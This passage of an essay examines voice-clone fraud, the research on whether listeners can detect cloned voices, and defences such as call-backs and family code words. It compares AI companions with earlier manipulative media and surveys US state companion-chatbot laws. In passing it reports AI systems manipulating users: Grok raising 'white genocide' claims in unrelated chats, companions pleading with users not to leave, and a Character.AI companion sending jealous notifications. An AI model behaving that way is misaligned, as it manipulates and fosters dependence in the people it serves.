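A stranger's claim about a cartel is easy to dismiss, but Del Mastro thought she recognized her daughter's voice confirming it. She could probably attribute any oddity in the voice to her daughter's fear, since few parents know exactly what their adult child sounds like when terrified. Her own fear made it seem too dangerous to hang up and check, and the constant orders left her little chance to make the call that would have settled the matter.

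The voice may have been an actor's. If it was, then fear and haste can lead a listener to accept an imperfect imitation, and better cloning may add less to the danger than one might expect.

Fraudsters can also fake the evidence people might use to check a voice. *When Your Clone Calls* (Šlerka, 2026) describes a call in July 2025 to Sharon Brightwell, another American, whose phone displayed her daughter's number. Arshad recounts how a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong suspected a scam in 2024 but paid out about $25.6 million after a video call. Everyone else on the call looked and sounded like a colleague, but all of them were fake. That fraud used faces as well as voices, but it shows that someone can rightly suspect a scam and still be persuaded.

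### Can listeners hear the difference?

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 Americans. They then tested 604 listeners in two experiments, using clips that averaged about five seconds.

In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers didn't tell them that some of the voices might be artificial. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one of the two was a clone, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time, which Barrington and colleagues summarise as approximately 80%. The median was 11% for two different people with similar voices, so listeners weren't just answering "same" to everything.

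These figures give a rough idea of how much a recognised voice is worth as evidence. One can divide how often listeners hear a match when the right person is speaking by how often they hear one when it is an impostor:

Impostor with a similar voice: 100 ÷ 11 ≈ 9

Impostor with a clone: 100 ÷ 83 ≈ 1.2

Suppose a woman thinks a caller is equally likely to be her daughter or an impostor. If the only possible impostor is someone whose natural voice is similar, hearing a match should make her think the caller is nine times as likely to be her daughter as an impostor. If the impostor would use a clone of her daughter's voice, a match should barely change her mind. This is only an illustration, because the listeners in the experiment had never met the speakers, but it helps explain why relying on a familiar voice is normally sensible and why cloning makes it much less so.

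In the other experiment, 300 people heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. They judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately, so Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a caller talking with open-ended questions. Del Mastro would have found this hard, because the man had ordered her not to speak.

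Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*) asked whether artificial voices have begun to sound more human than real ones, as some artificial faces look more real than photographs of people. In each of three experiments, 50 British listeners heard single sentences and labelled each voice human or AI-generated. The researchers used recordings of 40 real speakers, clones of the same speakers, and 40 AI voices that didn't imitate anyone in particular.

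| Voices in the experiment | Real voices labelled human | Clones labelled human | Generic AI voices labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generic AI | 81% | – | 41% |
| Real and clones | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Listeners could hardly tell the cloned voices from real ones, though the clones didn't sound more human than the real voices. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have made the real voices harder to recognise as real.

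Listeners were also less likely to judge real voices human when they heard them among clones. They called the same 40 recordings human 81% of the time in one experiment, but only 62% of the time in the one with clones. The two experiments used different groups of people, but the difference fits Dennett's fear that counterfeit people would make everyone doubt the real ones.

Unlike those two studies, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested voices in a scam setting, using scripted openings for fraudulent calls about a bank account, taxes, a lottery and a prize. Human speakers recorded eight clips, and software generated eight more from the same scripts. The 22 listeners correctly identified clips as human or AI 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, but both versions had the same scripted "uh" and "um".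 Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

That result is less alarming than it seems. Only two people recorded the human clips, so one stilted reader could have changed the score considerably. The AI voices were also stock voices, not clones, so the experiment tested how realistic AI voices sound, not whether they can pass for a particular person.

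The people in these experiments were also concentrating on the voices, unlike someone who has just heard that her child is in danger. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, had 30 people do a simple memory task while judging whether newsreaders' voices were real or cloned. The task didn't generally make them less accurate, but it is hardly comparable to a ransom demand, so this is weak evidence that frightened people would do as well.

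### Voices the listener knows well

A mother has heard her daughter's voice thousands of times, unlike a stranger's. That familiarity might help her notice a poor copy, or it might make her accept one sooner.

Gohsen and colleagues review 12 earlier studies, most of which found accuracy between 50% and 80%. In one, participants heard a clone of a university professor they knew and correctly identified it 37% of the time. They could answer "no idea", so that score isn't directly comparable with the 50% expected from guessing.

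In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Strangers tended to rate the clones as more trustworthy and competent than the real recordings. People who knew the voices rated the clones lower than the recordings or about the same, and they gave higher ratings when a clone sounded more like the speaker. *A barrier or a booster?* (2026), an experiment on emotion in Mandarin speech, found that listeners were slower to recognise fear in an artificial version of a familiar voice than in a stranger's. They may have sensed that something was wrong, but a delay in a reaction test doesn't show that they would hang up on a caller who sounded like their child.

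A familiar voice may influence listeners less than the belief that the person is speaking. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026) tested animated characters with the cloned voice of a lecturer known to 17 students, or of an online content creator known to 65 other participants. Participants often recognised the voice but attributed little of the real person's personality to the character. The content creator's voice also didn't detectably bring trust in the character closer to trust in the creator. Participants could see that the character wasn't the real person, whereas a fraud victim probably trusts a cloned voice because she believes the person is speaking. The clips were short, though, and nobody heard the voice of a close relative.

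Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher, told Arshad that people tend to drop their defences when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know. But her research compared voices on the television show "Shark Tank", according to the University of Cincinnati's *How scammers can persuade you with AI* (2026). That research is better evidence about business pitches than about calls from a relative in danger.

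Most of these researchers measured what listeners noticed or felt, not what they would do. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) came closest to reproducing a real fraud. It simulated a scam call with seven pairs of relatives or friends, using a cloned familiar voice and a trusted number. The researchers found this combination highly persuasive in getting people to do what the caller asked. Seven pairs are too few to estimate a success rate, and it is hard to separate the effect of the voice from that of the number.

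Researchers can also play a recorded scam call to many people and ask whether they would comply. But the "sister" in the recording is a stranger to the listeners, so this tests their response to the story more than the effect of recognising a familiar voice. A better experiment would give people the same request in either a known or an unknown voice and record what they did. To resemble Del Mastro's call, it would also have to frighten them, which few ethics committees would approve.

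### What the FBI's figures count

The FBI's annual report on internet crime in 2025 has a section on AI for the first time. It covers 22,364 complaints and losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. PPC Land puts the totals for all internet crime at 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses, so the AI section covers about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

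The FBI counted complaints that referred to AI in any way, so its figures don't isolate cloned-voice fraud. Fraudsters also use AI to make fake social media profiles, identity documents and videos. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) reports that investment scams accounted for more than $632 million of the losses. That leaves about $261 million for all other kinds of fraud, including family-emergency calls. Losses from cloned voices could exceed $261 million, because some investment scams might use a cloned celebrity voice.

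The count also depends on what victims notice. Someone who never realises that a voice was artificial won't mention AI, while someone who has read about cloning may blame AI when a person imitated the voice. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI has said its AI figures may be too low, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That figure may be a minimum for AI-assisted fraud in general, but it can't be one for cloned voices, because nobody knows how much of it involved them.

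Many fraud victims also never report the crime to the FBI. A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, estimated that scams cost American adults about $68 billion in 2025, more than three times the FBI's total for internet crime.

Older people accounted for $352 million of the AI-related losses, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Gallup found no difference between age groups in how often people fell victim to scams, so older people aren't necessarily easier to fool and may just have more savings to lose.

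### Calling back and code words

If listeners can't rely on a voice, they need evidence that the caller doesn't control. The simplest way to get it is to hang up and call the relative on a number they already have. A Federal Trade Commission alert from November 2026 warned that scammers can clone a loved one's voice, and Huffman advises verifying any unexpected request for money this way. Calling back would help even in a case like Brightwell's, because a scammer who fakes a number doesn't normally receive calls made to it.

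A family code word, agreed in advance, also lets the listener check the caller's identity during the call. A recording may be enough to clone someone's voice, but it won't contain a word that the family has kept private. Participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw no other immediate defence against cloned-voice calls.

For *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94, many of whom already had code words. One woman had improvised when a caller claimed to be her grandson. She said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up.

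These defences have limits. A relative may not answer the phone, and a person in a real accident may forget the code word. Some people in the focus groups had stopped answering unknown callers and so missed urgent medical messages. The biggest difficulty, as LaRubbio and colleagues point out, is that listeners have to suspect a call before they check it, and a good clone gives them little reason to suspect it.

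A family can reduce the difficulty of judging a cloned voice by agreeing to check every urgent request for money, however genuine it sounds. Then nobody has to spot the fake or feel guilty about doubting a frightened child. This fits the idea of autonomy as self-government, because people decide calmly in advance how they want to act when too frightened to think clearly.

Such habits matter particularly for people who depend on voices. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of blind people and people with low vision, one participant worried that voice checks might be "precisely the channel most vulnerable" to an AI attack. Another participant's family had adopted code words without advice from any institution.

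### Clones made with consent

A voice clone can be used without deceiving the listener. Jennifer Wexton, the congresswoman who lost her speech to illness, chose to speak through a clone of her own voice. Kuch and colleagues argue that people should be able to track, change or withdraw their consent to voice cloning. This seems important because someone who spends an afternoon recording their voice can't foresee every sentence that software will later produce from it.

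Even a clone of the user's own voice could serve someone else's purposes. *VoiceMorph* (2025) cites research in which people responded more favourably to voices that sounded like their own, and Kuch and colleagues cite studies in which this similarity increased trust. A company could therefore blend a customer's voice into its shopping assistant's to gain their trust. A customer who had agreed to be recorded for security checks would not have agreed to this use, and might not recognise their own voice in the assistant's.

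The actor James Earl Jones agreed to let software recreate his voice as Darth Vader from old recordings. In May 2025, after his death, Epic Games used the recreated voice with his family's approval for a character in the game Fortnite that players could talk to. Players soon got the character to swear. An actor who agrees to the use of his voice for scripted lines hasn't obviously agreed to its use in unscripted conversation. Fans know that they aren't talking to Jones, but they may still trust his voice more than a stranger's if it starts recommending products.

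The dead can't object to the cloning of their voices, and their relatives may disagree about it. For the 2021 documentary "Roadrunner", about the late chef Anthony Bourdain, the director Morgan Neville used software to speak some of Bourdain's written words in his voice. Neville said he had checked with Bourdain's widow and literary executor, but Ottavia Busia, whom Bourdain had married, publicly denied giving her approval. The words were Bourdain's own, but the film didn't tell its audience that he had never recorded them. His family's permission, however clear, wouldn't have resolved this, because relatives can't consent to a deception on the audience's behalf.

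A bereaved daughter who gives a companion her mother's voice knows that her mother is dead, so the clone doesn't mislead her about who is speaking. The main risk to her autonomy is therefore the emotional dependence that any companion can create. Her mother's wishes, ideally recorded while she was alive, still matter, and so may those of a brother who can't bear to hear the voice again.

### The law on cloned voices

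The family-emergency call is fraud, which is illegal whether or not the caller uses a cloned voice. In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission also restricted cloned voices in automated calls, ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 telephone law that generally requires callers to get consent before using such voices.

The ruling followed a robocall that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington and colleagues report that Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind it, was fined $6 million and the telephone company that transmitted the calls was fined $1 million. The commission fined Kramer for faking the number that the calls appeared to come from, not for cloning the voice. In June 2025, a jury acquitted him of criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating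 a candidate.

Other laws protect the speaker. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives people, famous or not, a right to control commercial uses of their voice, including imitations. Since 2025, California has required the consent of a dead performer's estate for many uses of the performer's digital replica. In New York, two voice actors sued the company Lovo, alleging that it had sold clones of their voices without permission. In July 2025 a federal judge let their main state-law claims go ahead but dismissed most of their federal ones. In April 2025, members of Congress reintroduced the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would create a national right over digital replicas of a person's voice and likeness.

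The European Union's AI Act puts more emphasis on the listener. It requires companies to mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it, and anyone who uses a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, with some exceptions. Fraudsters will ignore the disclosure rule, but documentary makers and advertisers have good reason to follow it.

Consent laws are hard to enforce if nobody checks for consent. In March 2025 Consumer Reports tested six cloning products, and Arshad reports that four of them, including Lovo's, let researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio after they ticked a box saying they had the right to. Tennessee's law also covers software, but only if its primary purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission. A cloning service with many legitimate customers could argue that this is not its primary purpose.

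## How this differs from earlier manipulative media

Companies and fraudsters knew how to manipulate people's feelings long before chatbots existed. Research on radio, advertising and social media is a good guide to how much harm to expect from AI companions and cloned voices if they mostly repeat what those media did, but it may be falsely reassuring if they do something new.

### Friends on the radio

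Around 1950, American radio stations carried a late-night programme called "The Lonesome Gal", whose host spoke to each listener as though he were her tired boyfriend. Thousands of men wrote in to propose marriage. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl used the programme as an example in "Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction" (1956), the essay that introduced the idea of a parasocial relationship. They defined it as a "seeming face-to-face relationship between spectator and performer" (quoted in Reagle, *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*). They called the intimacy an illusion because it was bound to be one-sided. As Schramm explains in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships*, the performer's actions can reach the viewer, but the viewer's reactions can't reach the performer.

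Horton and Wohl thought most of these bonds were harmless and saw a problem only when one became "a substitute for autonomous social participation". Later research has been fairly reassuring. In 1985 Alan Rubin, Elizabeth Perse and Robert Powell found that lonely people were no more likely than others to feel such a bond with television newsreaders. After the comedy "Friends" ended in 2004, Keren Eyal and Jonathan Cohen surveyed students who had watched it and found that losing a favourite character hurt less than the end of a real relationship. These bonds can still influence people, though. AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction* describes a viewer who trusts a familiar news anchor's account of events more than a stranger's.

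A companion differs from a radio host because it replies to the individual user. Hosts did get some response from their audience. *Our Unseen Friend*, a study of the folk singer Woody Guthrie's early radio work, describes how he used slow feedback from listeners to shape his on-air persona by trial and error. But Guthrie was adjusting to an audience as a whole, while Daniel's replies changed with what Brandie had said. Horton and Wohl described the parasocial bond as "not susceptible of mutual development", but Brandie's bond with Daniel did develop, even if she was the only one who felt anything.

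### ELIZA and the secretary

Computers could reply to people by the mid-1960s. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that imitated a psychotherapist by searching each typed sentence for keywords and rearranging the rest. If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", the program could match "you" and "me", keep the words between them and answer "What makes you think I hate you?" It needed no information about hatred to do this. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. The user assumes the question has a purpose and supplies the understanding the program lacks.

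Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human. He thought its illusion of understanding might lead people to trust a computer's judgement, and wrote that "a certain danger lurks there". In his best-known example, his secretary, who had watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. By 1976 he had concluded that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, 2024).

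That conclusion goes well beyond the anecdote. Wanting privacy isn't a sign of delusion, since people also want it when they write in a diary. The project's researchers also found signs that Weizenbaum had tidied up ELIZA's most famous conversation before publishing it, and he may have combined several conversations. ELIZA is better evidence that people respond socially to a machine than that they lose their judgement.

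The secretary's reaction is a problem for Weizenbaum's own remedy, however. He wrote in 1966 that a program's "magic crumbles away" once someone explains how it works, but she had watched him build this one. UC Davis' *Considering the Dangers as Artificial Intelligence Gets Smarter, More Rapidly Adopted* describes a similar reaction in a recent exercise study. The researchers told every participant that a chatbot would be sending the messages, but some still reported thinking they were texting a person.

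ELIZA discarded almost everything its users typed, so they could hardly build a relationship with it over months, and nobody sold subscriptions to it. Modern companions store information from past conversations, and companies usually run them for profit.

### What advertising achieves

The journalist Vance Packard warned in *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957) that advertisers were using psychology to steer people without their knowing it. That same year the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised popcorn sales by more than half by flashing "Eat popcorn" on a cinema screen too briefly for anyone to notice. He later admitted that he had too little data for the result to be meaningful.

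In a 2021 study of television advertising for 288 brands, the economists Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman found that 1% more advertising raised sales by about 0.014% for the median brand. Doubling the advertising would therefore raise sales by roughly 1%.

Political advertisements seem to be about as weak. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. They showed people either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then asked about the candidates. The 49 campaign advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by an average of 0.049 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. The researchers also looked for voters or types of advertisement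 with much larger effects and found little sign of them.

These were survey experiments, but Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured votes and reached a similar conclusion. The advertisements they tested appeared more than 1.1 million times and had a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote. Presidential candidates are also unusually well known, and The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* reports that television advertisements have larger, though still small, effects in races such as those for the House of Representatives.

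In the eight-week experiment on basic income, Velez and colleagues found that the covert assistant moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, almost exactly what Coppock's team found for an advertisement. The single open conversation moved it by 0.49 points. The comparison somewhat favors the chatbot, since Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it. Even so, a conversation that answers a person's objections is probably more persuasive than a thirty-second film, provided the person agrees to talk.

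### Cambridge Analytica and targeting

In March 2018, newspapers reported that a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook put the number at up to 87 million, most of whom had never taken the quiz but had a friend who did. Cambridge Analytica had worked for Ted Cruz's and then Donald Trump's presidential campaigns, and it boasted of matching messages to voters' personalities. People feared that it had secretly identified and exploited each voter's weaknesses.

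Taking the data was a serious wrong, whatever Cambridge Analytica did with it. But after a three-year investigation, Britain's Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that the company had mostly used widely available techniques and that some of its staff doubted their accuracy. Nobody has shown that the company's targeting changed the result of an election.

There is some evidence that matching advertisements to personality makes them more persuasive. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues matched beauty advertisements on Facebook to people's likely extraversion, and purchases rose by about half. But only 390 of the three million people the campaign reached bought anything. Facebook's software also influenced who saw each version, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

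In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues ran a better test of targeting in politics. They used earlier results to choose the most promising message for each person, and this worked about 70% better than their other strategies. Targeting people by several characteristics did no better than targeting them by one. The advantage also depended on the issue. Velez and colleagues note that opinions on basic income moved whether or not the messages were targeted, while views on an immigration policy shifted clearly only with targeting.

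A large relative gain can still be small in absolute terms. If an ordinary advertisement moved voting intentions by 0.7 points and targeting made it 70% more effective, the new effect would be:

0.7 × 1.7 ≈ 1.2 percentage points

This estimate applies a gain measured on policies to candidates, so it is only a rough guide. A shift of that size falls far short of controlling what voters think.

### Feeds that adjust themselves

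A nudge is a feature of someone's surroundings that predictably changes what they choose without forbidding any option or changing prices much, such as fruit placed in front of the chocolate cake. *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2016) argued that software had made nudges far more powerful. A speed hump slows every vehicle the same way, even an ambulance, whereas Google Maps suggests a new route as soon as the driver ignores the first. Yeung called this a hypernudge because it is personal and constantly updated, using data on both the individual and other people.

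Yeung's main example was Facebook's News Feed. The average user had about 1,500 posts available each day and looked at 300, so the company's ranking largely determined what people saw of their friends' lives. A single change could affect millions of people at once. Yeung doubted that users had meaningfully consented, since by one estimate a person would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policies they accept.

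Experiments suggest that social media feeds have weak effects on feelings and opinions but a stronger effect on how much time people spend on them. Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether their friends' emotions would spread to them. When it hid some of the positive posts, users' own posts contained about one fewer positive word per thousand. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the site, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change.

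Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid people to use their phones less and let them set limits on their own use. In 2022 they estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use, which approximates the share of use that people wouldn't endorse. Social media feeds therefore give more reason to worry that AI companions will make users dependent than that they will persuade them.

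### The confidence trickster

Confidence tricksters won their victims' trust without any of this technology. In *The Big Con* (1940), the linguist David Maurer described gangs that befriended a wealthy traveller, let him win a little money and sent him home to fetch more. They sometimes staffed an entire fake betting shop to deceive him. The gang members were attentive, remembered what the victim told them and hid their intentions, but they could deceive only a few people at a time.

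| | Answers back | Adapts to one person | Remembers | Hides its source or aim | Cheap per person | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Radio or television host** | Rarely, by letter | No | No | Sometimes | Yes | For a few fans |
| **ELIZA** | Yes | Reuses the person's words | Barely | Hides its lack of understanding | No, in the 1960s | No good evidence |
| **Mass advertising** | No | No | No | The aim is usually obvious | Yes | No |
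| **Targeted political advertising** | No | Usually by group | Stores data on people | Often hides why it chose them | Yes | No |
| **Social media feed** | Only by changing what it shows | Yes | Yes | Hides how it ranks posts | Yes | Yes, because friends are there |
| **Confidence trickster** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **AI companion** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often hides how the company tuned it | Yes | For some users |
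| **Cloned voice in a fraud** | If the fraudster uses it live | Copies someone the person knows | Only what the fraudster knows | Yes | Increasingly | During the call |

An AI companion differs from a human trickster mainly in cost and in its maker's intentions, which may not be harmful. The trickster also lies about who he is, while a companion sold as software is presented as what it is.

### The case for continuity

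Adults have had similar worries about one new medium after another. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. She compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Earlier critics had feared "reading mania", and later ones blamed comic books and then television for youth violence.

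Orben describes a cycle in which the public becomes alarmed about a new technology, and politicians take up the cause but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists start almost from nothing, because nobody has a general theory of how technologies affect people. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* adds that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to think it corrupts the young.

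Orben's history is a good reason to distrust early alarm, including alarm about companions. But it explains why people become afraid, and what they fear may still be harmful. As people get used to a technology, they may lose a mistaken fear, or they may stop noticing a loss. Dworkin and Christman raised the same difficulty about endorsement. Orben doesn't recommend waiting for certainty. She cites David Collingridge's warning that by the time a technology's harms are clear, society may depend on it too heavily to control it easily.

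An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute contends that in many areas AI mostly makes old methods of manipulation easier. Political lies, it argues, were already easy to write, and the hard part was getting people to see them. It also notes that studies found no meaningful effect of Russia's social media accounts on voters in 2016.

The argument fits companions less well, because a companion already has its user's attention. The small average effects are also less comforting than they were for advertising, because chatbot users seem to vary more than voters. Coppock's team found little sign that some kinds of voter were much easier to persuade, but Kirk and colleagues found opposite trends among their participants.

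### What is new

These systems might differ in kind from earlier manipulative media because they can tailor replies to each user, create a bond that seems mutual, and impersonate a known individual.

Tailored replies are old, since any good salesman adjusts what he says to the customer. The change is in their cost, but a large enough change in cost can alter who gets hurt. A fraud is worth attempting when its chance of success, *p*, multiplied by the money it would bring in, *G*, is greater than its cost, *C*:

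*p* × *G* > *C*

Suppose a scammer spends $2,000 worth of time winning each target's trust, and one target in ten pays. To profit, he needs targets with more than $20,000 to lose. If software could do the same work for $2, anyone with more than $20 would be worth targeting. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how people with modest savings could lose the protection of being unprofitable to target. Companion apps also depend on low costs, since they are thought to earn three cents an hour from subscriptions, which is too little to pay a person to keep someone company.

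Scale also lets a company compare replies across millions of conversations and use the ones that keep people talking longest, whereas a trickster can learn only from his own victims and his colleagues' stories. Yeung identified this practice in feeds, and companions extend it to conversations that seem to be with a friend.

Journalists and rival candidates can watch a television advertisement and object to it, but very few people besides the user hear what a companion says. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about subjects such as baseball. That was blatant enough for people to notice, but a slight preference for one side might go unnoticed for years.

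The apparently mutual bond between users and AI companions is new mainly because it combines features that used to exist separately. Broadcasters offered intimacy to millions of people but couldn't reply to them. ELIZA could reply, but it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Human friends reply and remember, but they have their own needs and limited time. An AI companion can give millions of people individual attention, while one company controls every copy of it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, it ended or disrupted many relationships on the same day.

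Impersonating a loved one isn't new either. In 1866 a butcher in Australia claimed to be Roger Tichborne, an English heir lost at sea twelve years earlier. Roger's mother met him in Paris and accepted him as her son, although he couldn't speak French, the language Roger had grown up with. Telephone fraudsters also posed as grandchildren in trouble long before they could clone a voice. But the Tichborne claimant relied on a long absence and a grieving mother's hopes, whereas a cloned voice can fool a parent who spoke to her daughter the day before.

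Voice cloning therefore has the best claim to be new in kind. Knight, who is sceptical about most other threats from AI, calls it a new capability and points out that it can do harm without reaching a large audience. Professional mimics could always copy a few famous voices, but hardly anyone could convincingly copy an ordinary stranger's voice on demand. Now that software can, a voice is much weaker proof of who is speaking.

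### Old media and the two tests

Asking whether people would endorse an influence if they knew exactly how it worked separates these media fairly well. Fraud with a cloned voice plainly fails this test. Yeung imagines a cafeteria that puts up a sign explaining why the healthy food is at the front. She thinks the sign might make the arrangement honest but also less effective. By contrast, the AI that argued against conspiracy theories worked about as well when people knew its aim.

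AI companions resemble ELIZA in that users often find them appealing even when they know they are machines. A user may be glad of this or wish the appeal would stop, and nobody recorded which Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary felt when she used ELIZA.

AI companions are also harder to refuse or leave than earlier media, although social networks present a partly similar problem. A radio listener who switched off lost only a programme, and people could ignore an advertisement without having to say goodbye. People who leave a social network lose touch with friends who stay, so they might find it easier to leave if everyone left together. That wouldn't solve the problem for companion users, because they would miss the companion itself and everything they have told it.

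The trickster also made it hard for his victim to leave, but only until he had the money. After that he wanted to be rid of the victim quickly. A company that sells companionship by subscription has no such reason to end the relationship.

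## Which rules and designs protect the user's autonomy?

People can grow attached to a companion even when they know it is software, and some find it hard to leave. Lawmakers have still relied most on requiring companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine, probably because a notice is cheap and few companies object to it. More recent laws restrict how a companion behaves, but very few help users leave one.

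### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Telling people that an AI wrote a message may not make them sceptical enough to protect them from its influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some participants saw a label naming an AI as the author, some saw one naming a human expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no detectable difference to how far their views moved.

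An older field experiment suggests the opposite. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues had either a chatbot or a human worker make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When the chatbot said at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%, and customers ended the calls sooner.

Both results make sense if a label mainly gives people a reason to end a conversation they never asked for. People who stay and consider an argument seem to judge it much the same way whoever wrote it. Companion users chose to talk to software, so they already know what the label discloses.

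Repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't human might even do harm. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in "Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky" that an isolated person may feel more alone when a notice points out that their only source of support isn't human. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits the interviews and posts in which users grieved for companions they knew were artificial.

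Many users would rarely see the reminders anyway. California requires one after three hours of continuous conversation, and only for minors. The adults surveyed for *Self-Expansion Through AI* talked to AI socially for about five and a half hours a week, which comes to:

5.5 × 60 ÷ 7 ≈ 47 minutes a day

The reminder would reach only people who talk for much longer than that in one sitting. They may well be the ones in difficulty, but the suggestion to take a break is probably more useful to them than the statement that the companion is a machine.

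A notice could tell users what they don't already know, such as who paid for a recommendation or whether the companion has instructions to prolong conversations. Users in Yun and colleagues' study had mixed reactions to seeing their companion's hidden goals, but they could then judge its influence for themselves, which a notice saying "this is an AI" doesn't allow.

### What twelve American states require

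By September 2026 twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, compare them:

| Coverage or duty | States |
|---|---|
| Already in force | California, Hawaii, New York |
| Take effect in 2027 | Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington |
| Cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation | Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska |
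| Disclose that the chatbot is an AI | All twelve |
| Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | All twelve |
| Follow extra rules for minors | All except New York and Rhode Island |
| Estimate users' ages | Colorado, and Georgia in some cases |
| Escalate repeated or severe signs of crisis | Colorado, Georgia, Oregon |
| Stop the chatbot from claiming to be human to any user | Washington |

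Most of the other laws cover only chatbots that have humanlike features and can sustain a relationship. New York and California have since added much stricter rules for minors.

California's first law, SB 243, shows how little some of these duties require. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion by what it can do, including "meeting a user's social needs" and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition doesn't depend on marketing, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots.

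Suppose a woman of 30 and a boy of 15 use the same companion app. For both users, the company must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and referring people in crisis to a helpline. It must tell the woman that the companion is artificial only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. If the company knows the boy's age, it must also tell him that he is talking to AI, remind him every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and invitations to sexual conduct. If it doesn't know his age, he is entitled only to the same protections as the woman.

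Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But a companion could plead with both users to stay every time they say goodbye and still comply, because the law addresses false beliefs about what the companion is and immediate danger, but not dependence.

California went further for children in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI. It replaces SB 243's rules for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). A company must either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. From July 2027, companies that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a chatbot, submit to independent audits, and turn off long-term memory and push notifications by default. The notification rule addresses tactics like that of a Character.AI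 companion that sent one user notifications asking why she was with someone else.

### Limiting designs that foster dependence

New York's governor signed a stricter law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. From 1 January 2027 it will forbid companies to give anyone under 18 a chatbot with any of twelve "unsafe" features. Several of these, as New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines them, closely resemble what Kirk and colleagues call relationship-seeking behaviour:

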